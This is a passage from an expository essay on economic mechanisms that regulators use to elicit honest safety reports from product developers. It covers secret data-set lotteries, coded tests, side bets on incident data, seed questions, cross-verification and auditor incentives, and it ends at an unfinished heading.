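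With more data sets, the punishment can be milder. If the regulator chooses among N versions, each with a slightly different figure for good news, a lie succeeds about once in N attempts. Honesty then requires χ to be at most about −1/(N − 1), which is only −0.11 for ten versions.

### Why the threat is credible

The regulator doesn't have to commit to any of these responses. When a report fits the data set the regulator sent, the regulator believes it, and already wants to approve a safe product and refuse an unsafe one. When a report doesn't fit, the regulator knows that the developer lied but not what the developer saw. If the regulator then returns to its initial belief that the product is equally likely to be safe or unsafe, the middle action is its best choice.

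The weak point is that Bayes' rule doesn't determine what the regulator should believe after an off-path report. The regulator might reason that only a developer with bad news has a motive to lie, conclude that the product is unsafe, and refuse it. A developer with bad news would then do no worse by lying than by telling the truth, and lying would give it about a 53% chance of approval.

The regulator can meet this objection by making sure that no report is impossible. Suppose that in 2% of cases, chosen without regard to safety, each data set produces the figure that normally means good news in the other one. (The 2% and the resulting payoffs are illustrative and don't come from any paper.) Honest developers will then occasionally send a report that doesn't seem to fit. Half of the developers who do so have safe products, so Bayes' rule gives the regulator a belief of 0.5 that the product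 is safe, and it chooses the middle action. A developer with bad news faces the same odds as before, so it still tells the truth. A developer with good news now gets about 0.88 or 0.89 on average instead of 1, because the regulator sometimes chooses the middle action even though the developer was honest. The regulator can reduce this loss by making the 2% smaller.

However, the regulator may be tempted to rig the lottery. In the two-data-set example, it would rather send A every time because A produces no errors, and the developer couldn't tell. But a developer that expected this would report 1 whenever it had bad news. If all the versions are equally accurate, the regulator has no reason to favour any of them. Otherwise, it may need to have someone with no stake in the result make the draw.

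### Results in code and results in plain language

Krähmer's general results cover both coded signals, which the sender can't read (Proposition 1), and signals whose meaning is plain, like the probabilities in the example (Proposition 2).

In a blinded drug trial, the staff see that patients in group 1 did better than those in group 2, but they don't know which group took the drug. They can therefore report the result without knowing whether it is good or bad news.

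A more elaborate code lets the regulator catch lies. Suppose a test can return any of N code numbers. For each developer, the regulator secretly picks two at random, one to mean "safe" and the other to mean "unsafe". The developer sees the number 14, say, but can't tell from it whether its product is safe. If it reports 14, the regulator looks up what the number means. If it reports another number, it will probably name one that the regulator didn't pick, which exposes the lie.

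For this to work, the developer only has to prefer the average outcome of honest reporting to whatever the regulator does after an invalid report. The regulator can then make N so large that nearly every lie produces an invalid report, and the developer does better by being honest. A developer that knew it had bad news might still want to lie, but the code prevents it from knowing. The code can also be error-free, so the regulator can learn the exact truth.

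When results are in plain language, the developer knows what they show before it decides what to report. Being punished must therefore be worse for the developer than reporting truthfully, even when the results are the worst possible. This is why the middle action had to be worth less than zero in the two-data-set example.

Plain results are harder to design when there are more than two possible truths. A developer with a bad product may want to claim it is mediocre or excellent, and one with a mediocre product may want to claim it is excellent. If the mediocre result showed which version the developer had received, the developer would know exactly how to claim its product was excellent.

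One solution is to give each truth a cluster of M slightly different results. An excellent product might come out as 0.990, 0.991 or 0.992, and a mediocre one as 0.500, 0.501 or 0.502. For each version of the data, the regulator independently picks one result from every cluster. A developer that sees 0.501 then learns almost nothing about which excellent result its version could have produced, so a lie has only about a 1/M chance of going undetected. The differences within a cluster can be tiny, in which case the regulator loses almost no accuracy and gets virtually the same payoff as it would with complete information.

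### Applying the method to a licence

In the licence example, the regulator can only grant or refuse. The calculations in this subsection and the next come from no paper.

If the results are plain, a developer that learns its product is unsafe has nothing to lose by lying, just as with random checks, so it will lie if it has any chance of success. With 20 equally likely data sets, each with its own figure for good news, a false claim succeeds one time in 20 and is worth 5 to the developer on average, compared with nothing for the truth.

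A fine solves this problem. With N equally likely data sets, the developer gets B with probability 1/N and pays F the rest of the time. It gains nothing on average by lying if

F ≥ B/(N − 1).

With two data sets, the fine must be at least 100, the value of the licence. The minimum fine falls to 25 with five data sets, about 11 with ten, and about 5.3 with 20.

These fines are much smaller than those needed for random checks. A regulator that checks one safeguard in ten will miss a lie about a single failed safeguard nine times out of ten, so it needs a fine of 900 to deter the developer. A regulator with 20 data sets catches the lie 19 times out of 20. A small fine also does less harm to an honest developer that makes a clerical error, although the developer may still have to reapply for its licence.

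The formula requires the data sets to be equally likely. If the regulator sends one of them 30% of the time, a dishonest developer will claim the good result that matches that data set, and the fine must rise to about 43. The fine must also rise if the developer can rule out some of the data sets. If 20 are in circulation but the developer can narrow them down to four, the regulator should set the fine as if there were only four, which raises it to 33.

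Blinded samples can make a fine unnecessary. Suppose the developer knows only the general 0.7 chance that its product is safe, and the regulator uses a code that is always accurate. An honest report then gives the developer a 70% chance of a licence, worth 70 on average. Under the code with 20 numbers, a lie succeeds only if the product is unsafe and the developer happens to name the number that means "safe", which has a probability of 0.3 × 1/19, or about 1.6%. Refusing the licence is enough to deter lying because a developer that lies gives up a 70% chance of a licence for a 1.6% chance.

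The refusal is also easy to justify. After an invalid report, the regulator can ignore what the developer said and go back to its initial belief of 0.7. Since that belief is below the 0.9 the regulator requires, it refuses the licence without assuming anything about why the developer lied.

A code with only two numbers is less reliable. A developer whose product has a 0.7 chance of being safe still prefers to report honestly, because swapping the numbers would reduce its chance of a licence to 0.3. But if its product has only a 0.3 chance of being safe, it will swap them, and the regulator cannot tell. Using more numbers removes this incentive by making most false reports invalid.

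### Information the regulator did not create

The method's main limit is that it applies only to information the regulator creates. A developer that has already tested its own product may know what the regulator's result will be, even if the result is in code.

Suppose a developer believes that its product is safe with probability p. Under the code with N numbers, it gets a licence with probability p if it reports honestly, and with probability (1 − p)/(N − 1) if it names a different number. Honesty is therefore at least as good as lying when

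p ≥ 1/N.

With 20 numbers, the developer is honest unless it is more than 95% sure that its product is unsafe, so the method can work even when the developer has a good deal of private knowledge. It fails with developers that know their products are dangerous, the ones the regulator most wants to identify. As with a developer that can read its result, only a fine or some other penalty will deter them from lying.

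A developer could also run its own test after receiving the regulator's data to find out what the code means. Coded results therefore work best when the regulator's test is the first one and would be expensive to repeat. Facts the developer already knew, such as those in an internal accident record, need a different kind of cross-check.

The developer can examine the whole data set as well as its headline result. If the versions contain different numbers of records or arrive in differently named files, the developer may be able to tell which version it has, even when the headline result is bad. The regulator must hide every such clue to keep the draw secret.

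### Two scales that run in opposite directions

A regulator can also remove a developer's incentive to lie without being able to detect lies. In *Cheap talk with private signal structures*, Ivanov and Sam (2022) prove this for a setting like Crawford and Sobel's, where the sender wants a somewhat different decision from the one the receiver would choose, except that their sender starts out uninformed. The receiver secretly chooses at random between two information structures, which determine what data the sender sees. Either one would reveal the whole truth to a sender who knew which was in use. With the right pair, the sender reports honestly however large the conflict of interest is, even if the receiver doesn't know its size.

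Ivanov (2023), in *Perfect Robust Implementation by Private Information Design*, extends the result to many other kinds of preference and gives an example. A company's leaders want to know how effective the human resources department is, but the department's manager, who wants it to look good, collects and reports the answers to the staff survey. The leaders therefore choose at random between two surveys and don't tell her which one they sent. One asks employees to rate the department's effectiveness from 0 to 100, and the other its ineffectiveness. The manager sees only the numbers, so raising them could make her department look worse.

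The manager must have no other way to learn the questions, such as from the employees. Ivanov contrasts this survey with university course evaluations, whose questions are not secret because they are the same every term. He also cites a 2007 McKinsey survey in which 36% of top executives said that managers hide, restrict or misrepresent information at least "somewhat" frequently.

Suppose a safeguard's strength is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1, and the developer's payoff is the regulator's estimate of that strength (the numbers are again not from any paper). The score measures strength half the time and weakness the other half. A developer that sees a score of 0.8 knows that the strength is either 0.8 or 0.2. If it reports 0.9 instead, the regulator's estimate rises by 0.1 in one case and falls by 0.1 in the other, so the developer gains nothing on average.

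This simple pair of scales works only if the developer doesn't mind risk. Suppose the developer's payoff is the square root of the regulator's estimate, which makes it dislike gambles. After a score of 0.8, reporting honestly gives it an average payoff of 0.67, while reporting 0.5 guarantees 0.71. Every developer would report 0.5 whatever its score, so the regulator would learn nothing.

The regulator can correct this by using nonlinear scales, scoring a strength of x as x to the power of ¾ in one version and as 1 minus that number in the other. A score of 0.8 now means a strength of about 0.74 (with a probability of 61%) or 0.12 (39%). Honesty is now strictly the best choice, because the developer gets 0.661 by reporting 0.8, compared with 0.657 for reporting 0.7, 0.655 for 0.9 and 0.630 for 0.5. As Ivanov stresses, the shapes of the two scales are critical for keeping the agent honest,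 and running them in opposite directions is not enough.

The regulator therefore has to know something about the developer's payoff. Ivanov reduces this requirement by showing that the same pair of scales can work for developers with different attitudes to risk if their payoffs satisfy a separability condition. Under this condition, the developer's private characteristics don't affect how the gain from a small lie in one version compares with the loss in the other.

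Since every score is possible on both scales, the regulator never receives a report that an honest developer couldn't have sent, and so doesn't need to threaten anyone. It also has no reason to prefer either scale, because both fully reveal the truth. But the method doesn't suit an all-or-nothing licence. If a licence requires a strength of 0.9, a developer that sees a score of 0.5 on the simple scales knows it will be refused if it is honest. If it reports 0.95 instead, it has an even chance of getting the licence.

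Ivanov traces the basic idea to a 1996 paper by Joel Watson. In Watson's model, the sender knows the truth, but only the receiver knows which action each message will lead to. The sender considers every possible matching of messages to actions almost equally likely. Ivanov's principal instead creates the agent's uncertainty by choosing what the agent sees, and needs only two information structures to do so. Ivanov compares the agent to a courier carrying an encoded message to which only the principal has the key. He also discusses a 2023 paper by Silva and colleagues, in which a sender gives the encoded message to one agent and the key to another. This can also produce honest reports, provided the agents can't talk to each other and want the same thing whatever the truth is.

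### Telling the developer less

A regulator that doesn't want to run a secret lottery can instead openly restrict how much the developer learns. Ivanov (2010), in *Informational control and organizational design*, studies a principal who limits the precision of an expert's information without seeing the information itself. An expert with less detailed information has fewer opportunities to distort the truth.

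Suppose a regulator must set an exposure limit between 0 and 1. The right limit is equally likely to be anywhere in this range, and the developer always wants a limit 0.2 higher than the right one. Each side's loss is the square of the distance between the limit set and the one it wants. If the developer knows the right limit exactly, it can credibly say only whether that limit is above or below 0.1, and the regulator's average loss is 0.061. That is little better than the 0.083 it would lose by asking nothing. If the regulator lets the developer set the limit, it loses 0.2 squared, or 0.04.

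The regulator does better if it lets the developer learn only whether the right limit is in the lower or upper half of the range. It then sets a limit of 0.25 or 0.75, depending on which half the developer reports. A developer that learns "lower half" would like 0.45 on average, which is closer to 0.25 than to 0.75, so it tells the truth. The regulator's average loss falls to 0.021. (These numbers are illustrative and don't come from Ivanov.) Wouter Dessein had earlier found that when preferences are fairly close, a principal should delegate the decision to a perfectly informed expert instead of asking for advice. Ivanov shows that controlling the expert's information reverses this result.

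The regulator can learn more by releasing information in stages. Ivanov (2011), in *Dynamic Informational Control*, constructs a two-stage procedure that fully reveals the truth if the expert's bias is not too large compared with the range of possible truths. His later method with secret scales does not need this limit on bias.

Telling the sender less can benefit both the sender and the receiver. *Optimal Information Design in Sender-Receiver Cheap Talk Interactions* (Arieli, Geffner and Tennenholtz, 2024) gives the example of a dealer with a work of art that is equally likely to be an original, a near-perfect fake or a fake that an expert could detect. The buyer gains 1 from buying an original and loses 5 from buying either fake. The dealer gains 1 from selling an original or a near-perfect fake, but loses 5 from selling a detectable fake because that would damage the dealer's reputation.

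A dealer who can tell the two kinds of fake apart will try to sell the near-perfect one, so the buyer never buys. If the dealer knows only whether the work is a fake, selling a fake yields an average payoff of −2, so the dealer prefers to admit that it is fake. The buyer then buys only originals, and each side gains 1/3 on average.

This works because the dealer doesn't want to sell every fake. A developer that wants a licence regardless of the truth has no such reservation, so telling it less doesn't make it honest if it can still read its results. Ivanov's 2023 paper makes the same point about any agent who always wants the decision-maker to choose a higher action. Such an agent can't communicate anything meaningful if everyone knows the information structure. A regulator deciding on a licence therefore has to keep the draw secret or be able to impose a fine.

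### Seed questions

The closest practical counterpart to these methods comes from structured expert judgement, in which analysts ask experts to estimate risks that have little data. In the Classical Model, developed by the mathematician Roger Cooke, the experts also answer seed questions. *Elicitation in the classical model* (Quigley, Colson and colleagues, 2018) describes these as questions from the experts' own field to which the analyst knows the answers.

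Experts typically give a best estimate for each quantity and a range meant to contain the truth, say, 90% of the time. An expert whose ranges contain the truth for only five of ten seed questions is probably overconfident, because a well-calibrated expert would do that badly only about once in 600 attempts. The analyst can then give this expert's other answers less weight, even before anyone knows whether they are right.

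Cooke and Goossens reviewed 45 expert panels conducted over 17 years, nearly all of which used seed questions. Analysts use these questions to measure each expert's performance, weight the experts when combining their answers, and test whether the combined answer is any good.

*Expert elicitation*, a review of 33 applications between 2006 and March 2015, found that fewer than a third of the individual experts were statistically accurate, which suggests that analysts should not assume an expert is reliable. Weighting experts by performance gave better results than weighting them equally in all but one application. However, this comparison used the same seed questions (questions with known answers) to set the weights and to judge the results, which favours performance weighting. The weights can rarely be tested on the target questions instead, because the true answers usually remain unknown.

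Cooke, Marti and Mazzuchi (2019) found that performance weighting improved predictions by 43% over a simple combination of the experts' median estimates. Combining the experts' full probability distributions with equal weights improved them by 29% over the same baseline. Much of the improvement therefore came from using the experts' stated uncertainty, and performance weighting added to it.

These studies are only indirect evidence about dishonest developers, because they measure how well experts judge, and most of the experts presumably had no reason to lie. A low score could result from honest mistakes or deliberate ones. An expert who can recognise the seed questions could answer those carefully and slant their other answers.

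A regulator could adapt the idea by hiding samples with known results among those it sends to the developer. Suppose it sends 100 coded samples and already knows the correct results for ten. A developer that falsifies five results at random has a 42% chance of altering at least one of the ten, and one that falsifies 20 has a 90% chance. If an undetected lie is worth 100 to the developer, the fine needed to deter it is at least 140 in the first case but only about 11 in the second. This calculation is not taken from a paper, and it assumes that honest tests make no mistakes. As with random checks, widespread falsification is much easier to deter than a few well-chosen changes. If the developer can identify the ten known samples, it can alter any of the other 90 without risk.

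## Cross-checking what the developer already knows

Much of what a developer knows about its product comes from internal tests, complaints and accident records that the regulator had no part in. The regulator can't secretly vary this information. But it may have information of its own, such as hospital reports of injuries or evidence of problems with a rival's similar design, and the developer may not know what the regulator has found.

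Outside information of this kind is often weak. Suppose the regulator has incident data that gives the right answer about a product 60% of the time, whether the product is safe or unsafe. In the licence example, favourable data raises the regulator's belief that the product is safe from 0.7 to only about 0.78, well short of the 0.9 it requires. The data can't settle the case, but the regulator can use it to deter lying.

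### Betting on the regulator's data

The idea comes from auction theory. Cremer and McLean (1988), in *Full Extraction of the Surplus in Bayesian and Dominant Strategy Auctions*, consider bidders who have information about each other that the seller lacks. For example, a company that thinks an oil field is rich has reason to expect its rivals to bid high too. The seller can pair each bid with a side bet on the rivals' bids, with terms that let an honest bidder break even and make a dishonest one lose. Cremer and McLean work out exactly when this earns the seller as much as he would get by knowing what every bidder was willing to pay. Roughly, the condition is that bidders with different valuations must also have different expectations about their rivals.

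A regulator can do the same with its incident data. A developer that claims its product is safe gets the licence, worth B = 100, but must also take a bet. It receives r if the data agrees with its claim and pays t if the data disagrees. If the data is right with probability q, two conditions determine the terms:

- A developer with a safe product breaks even on the bet, so qr = (1 − q)t.
- A developer with an unsafe product gains nothing on average by claiming that it is safe, so B + (1 − q)r = qt.

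The solution is t = qB/(2q − 1) and r = (1 − q)B/(2q − 1). (The calculations about this bet come from no paper.)

When the data is right 60% of the time, t is 300 and r is 200. Counting the licence, a liar ends up 300 ahead 40% of the time and 200 behind the other 60%, so it gains nothing on average. An honest developer has the same two outcomes with the odds reversed, so it gains 100 on average, the full value of the licence. The regulator breaks even because, among the 700 developers with safe products, it pays 420 of them 200 each and collects 300 each from the other 280.

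The regulator could drop the reward and only fine developers whose claims the data contradicts. This takes a smaller payment, but honest developers are then fined when the data is wrong.

| Data is right | Bet: developer pays | Bet: developer receives | Fine alone | What an honest developer keeps under the fine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 112.5 | 12.5 | 111 | 89 |
| 75% | 150 | 50 | 133 | 67 |
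| 60% | 300 | 200 | 167 | 33 |
| 51% | 2,550 | 2,450 | 196 | 4 |

In principle, data barely better than a coin toss is enough to make every developer honest without costing the honest ones anything on average.

The developer must make its claim without knowing what the data shows. An unsafe developer that knew the data was favourable would claim to be safe and collect 300. The regulator must also know how accurate the data is. If the regulator sets the terms for 60% accuracy and the data is only 55% accurate, a liar gains 25 on average and an honest developer loses a quarter of the licence's value.

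The regulator also has to grant the licence when its own data contradicts the claim. If only safe developers apply, this is the right decision, but it would be hard to defend in public after an accident.

### Limited funds and dislike of risk

A bet of this kind can't deter a developer that can't lose more than the licence is worth. If the licence is worth 100 and the developer can pay at most 80, it comes out at least 20 ahead even when the data exposes its lie. A regulator can still use the fine alone on a developer that can pay 167 but not 300, but this leaves honest applicants with a third of the licence's value. Regulators also have limited funds, and few could pay a developer 200 on top of its licence when the incident data turns out well.

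Risk aversion is a problem even for rich developers. Suppose a developer has 10,000, a hundred times the value of the licence, and judges gambles by the square root of its total wealth. If its product is safe, it will accept the bet for 60% data but decline the one for 51% data, because the risk of a nearly even gamble on about 2,500 outweighs the value of the licence. A smaller bet, in which the developer pays about 1,380 or receives about 1,330, would deter equally risk-averse liars. Honest developers would accept it, but the risk would cancel out nearly half of the licence's value to them.

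Very weak data is therefore useful mainly in theory. At 75% to 90% accuracy, the stakes are close to the value of the licence and resemble ordinary fines.

### Staking capital on a safety claim

*Incentive Aware AI Regulations* (Singh, Rodemann and colleagues, 2026) proposes a scheme that limits the stake in advance. Each AI provider pays a fee to enter the market and chooses one licence from a menu. The licence determines how much of the market the provider gets, up to a cap, based on how its model performs in the regulator's tests. The regulator must design the menu so that a provider whose model breaks the rules expects to earn no more than the fee from any licence, and therefore stays out, while a provider whose model complies expects to earn more than the fee from at least one.

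For example, suppose the rules require a model to respond safely in more than 60% of cases, and the entry fee is 100. The regulator offers a licence worth 167 if the model responds safely in one randomly drawn case, and nothing if it doesn't. A provider that knows its model is safe 60% of the time expects to earn about 100, which only covers the fee, so it has no reason to enter. A provider whose model is safe 90% of the time expects to earn about 150, so it gains by entering. The regulator can therefore tell from whether a provider pays the fee whether its model meets the requirement, without knowing how often the model is safe.

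Unlike the bet on incident data, this scheme can't cost a provider more than the entry fee, and the reward comes from the market instead of the regulator's budget. But a provider whose model only just complies has little to gain. At 61%, it makes less than 2 on average, so a risk-averse provider would probably stay out. The tests also have to measure the harm the regulator cares about, since the provider is betting on its test results and not on what happens to its customers.

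Singh and colleagues prove that such a menu can separate good providers from bad ones only if the set of forbidden models is closed and convex. Convexity means that mixing two forbidden models never produces a permitted one. A rule that error rates must be equal for men and women fails this condition, because a provider could comply by tossing a coin for each user to choose between a model that favours men and one that favours women. The mixture's expected earnings under any licence are the average of what the two unfair models would earn, so a menu that keeps out both models also keeps out the compliant mixture.

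### Creating a signal by private disclosure

A regulator with no useful outside data can produce some. Krähmer's *Information disclosure and full surplus extraction in mechanism design* (2020) shows that a principal who controls what an agent learns can keep part of the disclosure process private and so create the correlation that Cremer and McLean's bets need. *Private Information Design* (2025) applies a similar method to a seller and a buyer with several private characteristics, and shows that the seller can capture the whole gain from the trade by secretly designing what the buyer learns.

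The coded test from Krähmer's 2021 paper shows how this could work for a licence (the arithmetic is again not from a paper). The developer first claims that its product is safe, and the regulator then sends it the version with 20 code numbers. A developer that already knows its product is unsafe can tell that the number it sees stands for the bad result, so to support its claim it has to guess which of the other 19 stands for the good one. A fine of about 5.6 is enough to deter it, whereas it would have to stake 300 if the regulator relied on incident data that is right 60% of the time.

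A coded test can check what the developer already knows only as far as that knowledge predicts the test's result. For example, a coded test of the brakes would not expose a developer that had concealed a battery fire.

### Questionnaires with hidden rules

The regulator can also check a developer's answers against each other. *Complex Questionnaires* (Glazer and Rubinstein, 2014) studies a principal who can't verify any answer or punish anyone, but can make consistent lies hard to invent. The principal commits to accepting certain combinations of yes-or-no answers. Honest applicants tell the truth. Liars know only some of the patterns in the accepted answers, and choose at random among the combinations that fit those patterns.

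In their example, the principal wants scholars interested in at least two of three fields: law, economics and history. If he asks about each field directly, four of the eight possible combinations of answers are acceptable, so a liar who sees no pattern succeeds half the time. A slightly cleverer liar notices that everyone accepted who says no to one field says yes to the other two, and always succeeds.

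The principal can instead ask whether the applicant knows three particular books, each spanning a different pair of fields. A scholar interested in all three fields knows all three books, and one interested in exactly two fields knows exactly one book. The acceptable answers are therefore three yeses or a single yes. No single answer determines another, so the cleverer liar again succeeds half the time. With seven questions, that liar succeeds only one third of the time. But a liar who can see how two answers together determine the remaining one will still pass the three-book version every time.

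Glazer and Rubinstein call the number of answers a liar can combine in this way his rank. For any given rank, the principal can make the liar's chance of success fall extremely fast as the number of acceptable profiles grows, regardless of the number of unacceptable ones. Extra questions don't always help. In one example, a fourth question raises the liar's chance from 3/4 to 4/5. No questionnaire can stop a liar whose rank is at least one less than the number of acceptable profiles.

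This last result is a problem for a regulator that requires every safeguard to pass and asks about nothing else. Only one profile is then acceptable, and even the least sophisticated liar can see that the right answer to each question never changes. The regulator would have to add questions whose answers vary among good developers and are hard for a bad developer to invent, such as how incident logs change after a repair.

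The method may not work well on companies. In Glazer and Rubinstein's model, a liar abandons his true profile completely, but a developer with one failed safeguard would change only the answers it affects. A company can also hire former officials or compare notes with successful applicants. The model assumes that a liar can learn patterns but can't copy any particular accepted set of answers, so a regulator that publishes successful applications removes that protection.

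### Comparing two experts

Inventing a consistent story is harder when somebody else reports on the same facts. *Cross-verification and Persuasive Cheap Talk* (Atakan, Ekmekci and Renou, 2021) studies two experts with the same interests, who choose what to investigate and then report separately to a decision-maker. If they choose the same investigation, they see the same result, so conflicting reports prove that somebody lied, but don't show who.

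In the licence example, suppose two laboratories want the regulator to approve the product, and both see it fail a test. If one reports a pass and the other reports the failure, the regulator refuses the licence. It would also have refused after two honest reports, so the laboratory that lied gains nothing.

When the regulator has more than two possible decisions, it must respond to conflicting reports in a way that leaves the experts worse off than if they had told the truth, whatever they saw. Atakan and colleagues give an example in which the decision-maker's belief starts at 0.45 and the experts' preferred test moves it to 0.3 or 0.6. An expert working alone would misreport both results. With two experts, the decision-maker responds to conflicting reports by adopting a belief of 0.4 and choosing an intermediate action, which is worse for the experts than reporting either result truthfully.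 The paper's main technical result is that such a response always exists when the experts have chosen the test that suits them best.

Even if the experts report honestly, a test they chose may be of little use to the regulator. In the licence example, the laboratories would like a test that passes every safe product and 7/27 of the unsafe ones, just few enough for a pass to earn a licence. The regulator then gains nothing on average from granting the licence. Atakan and colleagues show that whenever the experts benefit from persuasion, there is almost always another equilibrium that benefits the decision-maker too. Here, the laboratories could run a perfect test and report it honestly, because the regulator would still refuse a licence if their reports conflicted.

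Atakan and colleagues show that the regulator can consult the experts one after the other, provided it reveals nothing about the first report to the second expert. The method also depends on the experts seeing the same thing. Two laboratories that run separate tests, each right 90% of the time, will disagree in 18% of cases even if both report honestly.

### Testing the auditor

When only one auditor has access to the facts, the regulator can sometimes test the auditor instead. Rahman (2012), in *But Who Will Monitor the Monitor?*, asks how to motivate a monitor whose observations are private and take effort. In his example, a restaurant owner, Ann, hires Bob to compare the till with the bills every night. He has no reason to count the money if she pays him a fixed wage, but if she pays him more for finding a mismatch, he can invent one.

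Ann solves this by secretly taking money from the till on some nights. On those nights she pays Bob only if he reports a mismatch, and on other nights only if he doesn't. Bob can't tell which report will earn his wage until he has counted the money.

A regulator could plant known faults in the products it sends to a safety auditor. Suppose it does this 10% of the time and the auditor's effort costs 1. Under Rahman's formula, the regulator pays the auditor about 1.11 for a clean report when it has planted nothing, and 10 for reporting a planted fault. An auditor that inspects earns 2 on average, or 1 after the cost of its effort. An auditor that never inspects also earns 1, whether it always reports a fault or never does, so slightly higher payments make inspecting the better choice. If the regulator plants faults only 1% of the time, the reward for reporting one rises to 100, much as bets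 must be very large when the data is weak.

Rahman points out that many organisations already do something similar. US airport security projects images of bombs onto inspectors' screens, and Amazon's Mechanical Turk includes images of known quality among those it asks workers to judge.

Under Ann's rule, Bob loses his wage for honestly reporting a mismatch if somebody else robbed the till on a night when Ann took nothing. To avoid this, a safety regulator would need to investigate every reported fault that it hadn't planted, and pay the developer for reporting the real ones.

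### Collusion and retaliation

Two laboratories that both want a licence granted can agree to report a pass whatever they find. Their reports then match, and the regulator can't detect the lie. Atakan and colleagues' result holds because neither expert gains by lying alone, but they could still gain by lying together. The regulator should therefore look for informants with opposing interests, such as a developer's competitor, although a competitor may have its own reasons to lie.

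Collusion also defeats tests of auditors. Rahman acknowledges that his scheme fails if the worker tells the monitor what the owner has secretly asked him to do. Similarly, a developer that knows which faults the regulator has planted can tell the auditor, which then collects its reward without looking for them. An equilibrium in which the developer keeps the secret still exists, but nothing forces the two to play it.

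A developer can also pay an auditor to ignore a real fault. If hiding the fault is worth 100 to the developer, it can offer a bribe of up to 100. To deter the bribe, a regulator that repeats one audit in five at random would have to ensure that an auditor caught filing a false report loses at least 500, for example in fines or future work (again, my own arithmetic).

Developers can silence informants with threats instead of money. Chassang and Padró i Miquel (2014), in *Corruption, Intimidation, and Whistle-blowing*, study a monitor who knows about wrongdoing but fears retaliation. If the regulator inspects only after a tip, the developer can infer from any inspection that somebody has talked. They find that a successful policy must weaken this connection, so that an inspection doesn't reveal what the monitor reported. Suppose the regulator has a tip about 5% of developers and inspects them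 all, along with a randomly chosen 10% of the others. Only about a third of the inspected developers were then the subject of a tip, so an inspection is much weaker evidence that somebody has talked.

### The Gujarat auditor experiment

The best field evidence on keeping auditors honest comes from the Indian state of Gujarat, where industrial plants had to submit pollution audits but chose and paid the auditors themselves. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) reports a two-year experiment that randomly assigned about half of 473 plants to a reformed system and left the rest under the existing one.

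In the reformed system, the researchers assigned private auditors to plants at random and paid them a fixed fee from a central fund. An independent agency repeated the measurements at a random sample of the audited sites, a step called back-checking. In the second year, the auditors' pay also depended on how closely their readings matched the repeated ones. A separate experiment in Gujarat instead changed how often the state inspected plants.

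Under the existing system, auditors reported that 7% of plants exceeded the particulate limit, when 59% actually did. Many of the reported readings fell just below the limit. Auditors in the reformed system were about 80% less likely to falsely report that a reading complied. The plants also reduced their pollution, by about 0.21 standard deviations on average, which suggests they had been relying on false reports to avoid the cost of compliance.

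The experiment changed several things at once, so it can't show how much each contributed. Back-checks probably made lying riskier, but random assignment and central payment also removed the auditor's reason to please the plant. A regulator that copied only the back-checks might get a much smaller effect. Pollution is also easier to check than past accidents or internal discussions, because a second team can return to the same chimney and measure again, although emissions may change between visits.

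### Developers that choose not to know

Every method so far relies on finding a conflict between what the developer says and what somebody else knows. A developer that never ran a test can truthfully say it has no evidence of danger, and it has no result that anyone could contradict.

The bet on incident data still lets a developer choose not to test. Suppose a developer knows only that its product has a 0.7 chance of being safe. If it tests the product and applies only if the result is good, it gains 70 on average under the terms for 60% data. If it applies without testing, it gains an average of 100 when the product is safe and 0 when it isn't, so its overall average is also 70. Even a small testing cost would therefore make it better off not testing, and all 300 unsafe products would then get licences.

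The regulator can give the developer a reason to test its product by raising the stakes. If the developer pays 450 when the data disagrees and receives 300 when it agrees, an honest developer still breaks even on the bet, but claiming that an unsafe product is safe now loses 50 on average. Testing first avoids this loss 30% of the time, so it is worth 15. If the test costs c, the developer will run it only if the amount it pays when the data disagrees is at least 300 + 10c. This calculation doesn't come from a paper either. If the regulator knows which test it wants, requiring that test is simpler.

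Even a developer that gains from investigating may choose how much to find out. *Covert Learning and Disclosure* (Escudé, 2024) studies a sender who learns in secret, at no cost, and can misreport what it finds only to a limited extent. The receiver ends up knowing everything the sender has learned if the sender can prove something that would leave it better off than if nobody had learned anything, even when the receiver interprets the proof as sceptically as possible. This holds even if the sender can prove its findings only in part, though disclosure often fails under partial proof when the sender doesn't choose what to learn. If the sender can't prove any such thing, its best equilibrium is to learn and report nothing.

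Escudé's sender therefore influences the decision by staying selectively ignorant, without deceiving anyone. In the licence example, a developer that can prove the result of any test will choose the same lenient test as the two laboratories and disclose the result honestly, so about 78 unsafe products get licences. Full learning doesn't help the regulator much here, because the developer has chosen to know little.

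According to Escudé, the receiver does best when the sender can prove only that the news is as good as it could possibly be. Anything less conclusive counts as cheap talk. The developer then has to run a perfect test to have any chance of a licence, and the regulator licenses only the 700 safe products. In practice, no test is perfect. A regulator would also find it hard to refuse a developer that had shown that its product was safe with probability 0.95, since that is above the regulator's own threshold.

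The possibility of further secret tests can push a developer to run better ones. In *Private Experimentation, Data Truncation, and Verifiable Disclosure*, Lou (2023) considers a sender who runs private experiments one after another and can stop disclosing at any point, but can't skip an earlier result to reveal a later one. In his example, a professor wants a raise from a dean who initially thinks the professor's research has a 1/5 chance of being good. The dean will give a small raise if this chance reaches 2/5 and a big one, worth slightly more to the professor, if it reaches 4/5.

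If the dean could watch every experiment, the professor would choose one that passes all good research and 3/8 of bad research, so that a pass would be just enough for the small raise. In private, however, he would be tempted to run a second, conclusive experiment after a pass and reveal it only if it succeeded. The dean foresees this and discounts the first pass. The professor does better to start with a stricter experiment, which passes only 1/16 of bad research and earns him the big raise straight away. Lou shows that under these conditions essentially everything the sender learns is revealed in equilibrium.

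A regulator can approximate Lou's condition by requiring developers to register and number their tests before running them, so that a gap in the numbers reveals a missing result. But the prospect of a bigger reward for stronger evidence is what pushes developers to choose a stricter test. Under an all-or-nothing licence, a developer whose evidence has reached 0.9 has nothing to gain by looking further.

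## Keeping the regulator's own tests secret

When a regulator can test a product itself, the developer weighs handing over its evidence against staying silent and taking the test. Silence becomes more attractive if the developer expects to pass, so a regulator with a better test may receive fewer voluntary reports. Lichtig and Mass (2024), in *Optimal Testing in Disclosure Games*, cite evidence of this from the stock market, where companies gave investors more informative earnings guidance after banks cut back their analysts' coverage.

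Lichtig and Mass ask which test a regulator should choose when it cares about both the test result and what the developer volunteers. They start from Dye's model of disclosure, in which the developer has evidence with probability q. A developer with evidence can reveal its product's true strength, x, or pretend to have none, but it cannot forge a result. The developer wants the regulator's decision to be as high as possible. The decision could be, for example, the size of a permit, which grows with the regulator's estimate of x. The regulator wants its decision to match x, and its loss is the square of the difference between them.

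Lichtig and Mass then give the regulator a test of its own, with a limited number of possible results, such as pass and fail. The regulator announces the test's rule, the developer decides whether to show its evidence, and the regulator sees the result and makes its decision. The test adds nothing if the developer has shown its evidence, so it matters only for developers that stay silent, some of which have no evidence while others are hiding it.

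### An uncertain pass mark

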